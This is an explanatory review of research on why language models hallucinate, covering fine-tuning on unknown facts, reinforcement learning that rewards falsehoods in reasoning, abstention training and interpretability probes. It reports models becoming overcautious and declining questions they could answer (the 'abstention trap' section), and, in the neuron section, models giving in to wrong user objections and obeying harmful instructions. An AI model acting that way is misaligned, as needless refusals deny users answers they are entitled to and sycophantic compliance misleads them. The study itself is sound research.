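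They first sorted questions by how well the model could already answer them. Each question came with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. The questions fell into four groups:

- *Highly known* (24%): the most likely answer was right with every set of examples. One such question asked who founded Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes).
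- *Maybe known* (23%): the most likely answer was right with only some sets. For the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan.
- *Weakly known* (17%): only random samples were ever right.
- *Unknown* (36%): none of the 170 answers was right.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When it was trained on equal numbers of each, its accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all of them, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

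Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern across many training sets as:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown examples. In the evenly split set, learning all the unknown examples raises *u* from 0 to 0.5. The predicted fall is about four points, close to the actual fall. The model also did worse on types of question that were not in the training set, but the effect was less than half as large.

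Training on nothing but unknown facts did the most damage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions outside the training set.

| Test questions | After 5 to 10 passes | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Highly known | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Maybe known | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 |

After fine-tuning, the model got many questions wrong that it had answered reliably before. Stopping training early or removing the examples with facts the model didn't know avoided most of the harm. The model scored 43.6% after training on facts it could only sometimes recall and 40.5% after training on the facts it knew best, apparently because it needed training on the less familiar ones.

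### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the smallest model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

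There are at least three possible explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows, new facts might use up the model's limited storage, or they might interfere with old facts about similar names. To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen 39 points with realistic names but no more than 4 points with codes.

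The number of new facts and the form of the training were the same for realistic names and for codes, so neither a general habit of guessing nor a lack of space in the model explains the difference. In a version with 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and by 2.1 with codes. Names that were part word and part code caused losses between these two figures. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it may become more likely to place Milan in Greece too.

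Interference between similar names may not be the only cause. This test covered only one kind of fact, but Gekhman and colleagues had seen errors spread to other kinds of question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports severe errors on unrelated questions when every fact of one type in the training set was new to the model.

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage. They froze a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, then penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. When the model didn't need to learn new facts, they could also train only its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.

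The loss was smaller with more realistic training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. Its accuracy on known facts fell by 2.6 points without the penalty and rose by 3.1 points with it. Developers also know about the problem, and according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on new facts is therefore probably a minor cause of false answers in frontier models, although nobody has published a comparable experiment on one.

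### Rewarding the falsehoods before a right answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model falsehoods it generated itself. Developers often score only the final answer, not the thinking before it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that suggests Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back and ends with the right answer. Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

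Researchers have studied GRPO, a common training method in which the model makes several attempts at each question. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and a share *p* of the attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). That is about 2.6 when one attempt in eight is right and 0.4 when seven in eight are. Training therefore reinforces right answers to hard questions most strongly, along with any falsehoods in the thinking that led to them.

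Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on questions about a set of stories and articles. They used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in attempts that ended in a right answer, and to turn each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement among four options. They then counted how often the model being trained chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded the attempt containing it.

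On average, the models chose rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen3-8B chose them 41.2% of the time before the reward and 44.9% afterwards. For falsehoods the models had generated on questions not used in training, the increase was 0.17 points. The increase for rewarded falsehoods was generally larger when the questions were harder, as expected from the formula, and it lasted through a second pass over the training questions.

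Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the increase for retracted falsehoods was within 0.2 points of the increase for those that weren't retracted, in every model. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", which let the models reject the falsehood, the models chose that option 7.23 points less often after the reward.

Multiple choice is a weak test of what a model would write on its own. The researchers didn't make sure the options included the true answer, and it appeared in only 39 of the 200 TriviaQA questions they checked, so the model was usually choosing between several false statements. On those 39 questions, it chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while its choices of the rewarded falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The models also gave rewarded falsehoods a higher probability after training when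 no options were shown. These checks suggest that the effect is real, but they don't show how many more false answers a user would see.

The training also raised the models' accuracy on new TriviaQA questions by an average of 3.2 points over two passes. But GPT-4.1-mini judged that 27% to 46% of the sentences in their thinking on TriviaQA contained a falsehood, so the models had many falsehoods to learn. The effect was about as strong with PPO, another reinforcement learning method, and a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model reduced it by only 0.5 points.

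Frontier models may be less affected if they make fewer false statements while thinking. Atmakuru and Goyal say their method is broadly consistent with what developers have published, but the leading companies don't disclose how they reward thinking on factual questions.

### Training a model to abstain

The same methods can teach a model to decline to answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer in every unknown training example with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

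In reinforcement learning, developers can score abstaining above a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it without documents on four sets of questions. On average, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% of questions, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. A version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, got 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong, so it never abstained. Compared with that version, the model rewarded for abstaining got 5.7 percentage points fewer questions right, a larger loss than the 1.1-point fall from before training.

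In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger drawback to the same kind of reward. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, as percentages of all questions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

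When a model is rewarded 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, it can become too cautious early in training. If seven attempts at a hard question are wrong and the eighth is "I don't know", the abstention earns the highest reward of the eight, so training makes abstaining more likely. This happens often early on, and the model may start declining questions it could have learned to answer. If it declines every time, all attempts earn the same reward and it stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

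KARL avoids the trap by training in two stages. In the first stage, for part of the training data, only right answers earn a reward. A group of attempts at a question that contains only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model, so the model can improve its recall before it learns when to abstain. The rest of the data in the first stage, and all the data in the second, uses a reward that depends on the whole group. If no attempt was right, an abstention earns a point and a wrong answer loses one. If any attempt was right, an abstention loses as much as a wrong answer. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, KARL led to 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 14 fewer right ones. The fixed rewards led to 32 fewer wrong answers and 21 fewer right ones.

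The trade-off between caution and correct answers also depends on details of the training. Wei and colleagues used the same starting model, the same three rewards and the same set of questions as Gao and colleagues, but their version of Llama was much less cautious, getting 43.8% right and 30.9% wrong. These models are small, but commercial models can be cautious too, since GPT-5 mini declined more than half of the questions in SimpleQA.

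A fixed reward trains a model to be equally cautious with every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues had the same aim but failed to make models behave differently at different targets. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training models to state their confidence worked better. Their false answers fell quickly as the required confidence rose, and they kept their accuracy when no confidence was required. Those tests used competition-style mathematics, where a model can work through a problem before judging its answer, but it has much less to check in a question about a harmonica player.

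## What activity inside the network shows

A developer who can run a model on their own computers can read the numbers that the network computes as well as its answers. Each layer calculates a long list of these numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the main list that each layer passes to the next has 2,304 entries. Unlike parameters, activations change with every question.

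Researchers study activations mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for example to predict whether an answer is right. Allen-Zhu and Li used one to read an invented person's employer from a model's activations. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and observe the effect on the answer.

A probe can't show what causes an answer. If a model is usually wrong about obscure musicians, a probe that detects obscurity will predict its errors well, even if the model doesn't use that signal when it decides whether to answer. If researchers raise the signal and the model starts declining questions, that shows the signal can affect the decision.

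### Features for known and unknown names

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to study how Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models process the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

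Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. One unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a non-existent Beatles song.

The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined some of them without any intervention. The model declined nearly all of them when the researchers raised the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when they changed the parameters so that no layer could write to that feature. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

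The features also influence recall. The models' attention layers contain components called heads, and some of these carry facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Raising the unknown-name feature made these heads take less information from the name, even when the name was famous.

The autoencoders came from the version of Gemma 2 without post-training, so the model had already learned to separate known from unknown names in pretraining. Post-training seems to have linked that distinction to declining to answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports similar behavior in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, where changing one familiarity signal could make the model decline every question about well-known names, or stop it from declining any about unknown and invented ones.

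### How a familiar name can produce a false answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this process in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They built a more interpretable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features, and used it to map which features influence which. They then tested the map by intervening in the real model.

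Haiku wrote "Pickleball" when continuing a text about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, but when a user asked the same question in a chat, it wrote that it was sorry and could find no record of him. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features. A name like Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball".

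The same mechanism can fail when the model knows a name but not the detail in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. The researchers' account has four steps:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features as usual.
2. Karpathy's name activates several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's does.
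3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model can't name one of his papers.
4. Having started to answer, the model picks a plausible title, in this case a famous paper from Karpathy's field.

The interventions mostly supported this account:

| Question | Change to "known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Raised | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
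| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppressed | Sometimes an uncertain word, such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher | Raised | An invented answer instead of an apology |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppressed | Eventually a refusal |

A model could get the question about the *Rockford Files* theme wrong in the same way, since it may recognise the series without recalling who played harmonica on the theme.

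On this account, failing to decline is enough to produce a false answer, without any special mechanism. Consistent with this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that among 32,768 features in a small model, one produced the opening word of refusals, but no comparable feature marked wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected the topic or the phrasing.

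Lindsey and colleagues' account is incomplete. Raising the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. Other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. The method also gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

### Whether the features matter at ordinary strengths

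A large enough change to a model's activations can produce behavior that its natural activations never would. Ferrando and colleagues made changes about twice the overall size of the activations themselves. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with values that occur naturally. They paired questions about known and unknown names, then copied the unknown-name feature's value from the question about the unknown name to the one about the known name. If that feature normally determines whether the model declines to answer, the model should then decline the question about the known name.

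The copied values reproduced only a small part of the difference in how often the model declined. Refusals rose only when the researchers pushed the feature beyond its natural range. The same kind of test did find an effect for a different signal, related to refusing instructions, so the method was sensitive enough to detect one.

Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the signal's naturally occurring values into questions about known names strongly increased refusals. Removing it from questions about unknown names had little effect, perhaps because other signals in Llama carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the signal had more effect than adding it. Familiarity probably influences whether these models decline to answer, but the published features account for only a small part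 of that influence.

### Recall and truth look alike

Familiar names also make false answers harder to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama has strong links with Chicago, so the model may produce this false answer in much the same way as a true one.

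To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They classed an error as associated with the name if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for right answers. About 16% of Llama's errors were of this kind.

Detectors told Llama's unassociated errors apart from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions, and it did so for 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones. The model's activations seem to reflect whether it is using something it has learned about the name, which it can do even when its answer is false.

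This also means that a probe can score well by detecting obscure subjects. Among subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% among the most-viewed subjects. A probe tested on both groups together could score well overall and still miss many errors about famous people.

### Hidden knowledge

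Calderon and colleagues found stored facts that models fail to recall by asking about them in different ways. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in activations. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks possible answers to the question:

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

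An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as P(True) or the probability of generating the answer. An internal score can also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones made eight pairs to rank, each with one right and one wrong answer.

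| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The full study had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models, and added the reference answer if it was missing. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. For example, ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50% would be a 40% gap. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

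On about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. More sampling is unlikely to help with these questions. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the reference answer. About two-thirds of the answers would still have been wrong, so hidden knowledge of this kind explains only a minority of these models' errors.

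Because *K* compares answers to the same question, the probe can't do well just by spotting easy questions. But it had an advantage over P(True) because the researchers had trained it on labelled answers from about 2,000 other questions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that output probabilities already contain most of what researchers call hidden knowledge. In its tests, models judged whether answers were valid, and how much more probable "yes" was than "no" ranked the answers almost as well as a probe did. The probe added 0.076 to the ranking score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. However, those tests measured how well models judge answers rather than recall them, and *Inside-Out* found that its probe did better even than P(True), a similar signal.

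Interventions offer separate evidence that some missing answers are in the network. Simhi and colleagues changed activations to try to make answers more accurate. This removed up to 22% of errors on questions the model had earlier answered correctly every time, but less than 8% on questions it had always got wrong. Most errors remained in both groups, so the method is far from reliable at bringing out stored facts.

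### Neurons associated with hallucination

Some researchers have looked for the source of false answers in individual neurons, the computing units inside each layer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, never declining to answer. A probe that could use only a few neurons learned to tell the two groups apart.

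In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, probes built on fewer than one neuron in a thousand classified 70% to 84% of new TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron probes on Natural Questions and on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, their accuracy was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, where the random-neuron probe did better.

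Gao and colleagues then amplified the selected neurons. The models generally became more willing to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading passages, give in to a user's wrong objection and obey harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which includes guessing an answer. Probes trained on the assistants also worked on the same models before post-training, so the tendency probably begins in pretraining.

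In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their probes also detected errors, but switching the neurons off had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2% with nine neurons off, and to 48.2% with random neurons in the same layers off. If the neurons caused false answers, one might expect accuracy to rise. However, the researchers counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer more often.

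The probe's choice of neurons also seems fairly arbitrary. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues selected across three sets of questions, 19 behaved much like neurons the probe had not selected. Retraining the probe on resampled data produced a different list, and no neuron was selected for all three sets. The signal is probably spread over many neurons, of which the probe selects a few representative ones.

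### Whether the signals carry over to other questions

A signal that detects false answers of all kinds should work on questions unlike those used to find it. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested neuron-based probes on six kinds of task with five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a probe was trained on and 0.563 on the other tasks. But the tasks included judging moral questions, classifying the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer isn't a failure to recall a fact. Cavus and colleagues used questions closer to factual recall and found better transfer. Their probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.72 on Natural Questions and 0.87 on biomedical questions.

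Probes may also learn shortcuts, such as associating longer answers with errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that no detector it tested beat chance on unfamiliar data. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes made for one model, perhaps because both mostly detect hard questions.

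Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove the shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to judge whether that word was accurate. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so the probe could not judge the word from the answer's length alone. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained only on TriviaQA and tested on two other question sets.

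| Model | HaluEval, ordinary probe | HaluEval, new probe | PopQA, ordinary probe | PopQA, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The new probes did better in five of the six comparisons, so some of the signal carries over, but it is modest, especially on PopQA's less familiar subjects. The design also doesn't rule out every shortcut. For example, if short answers are more often right, a probe could learn that "True" is usually correct for short answers and "False" for long ones.

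Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The main exceptions are Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and the three larger models in which Gao and colleagues looked for neurons. The strongest current models store far more facts, so the shares of their false answers that come from missing knowledge, failed recall and misplaced familiarity may be quite different.
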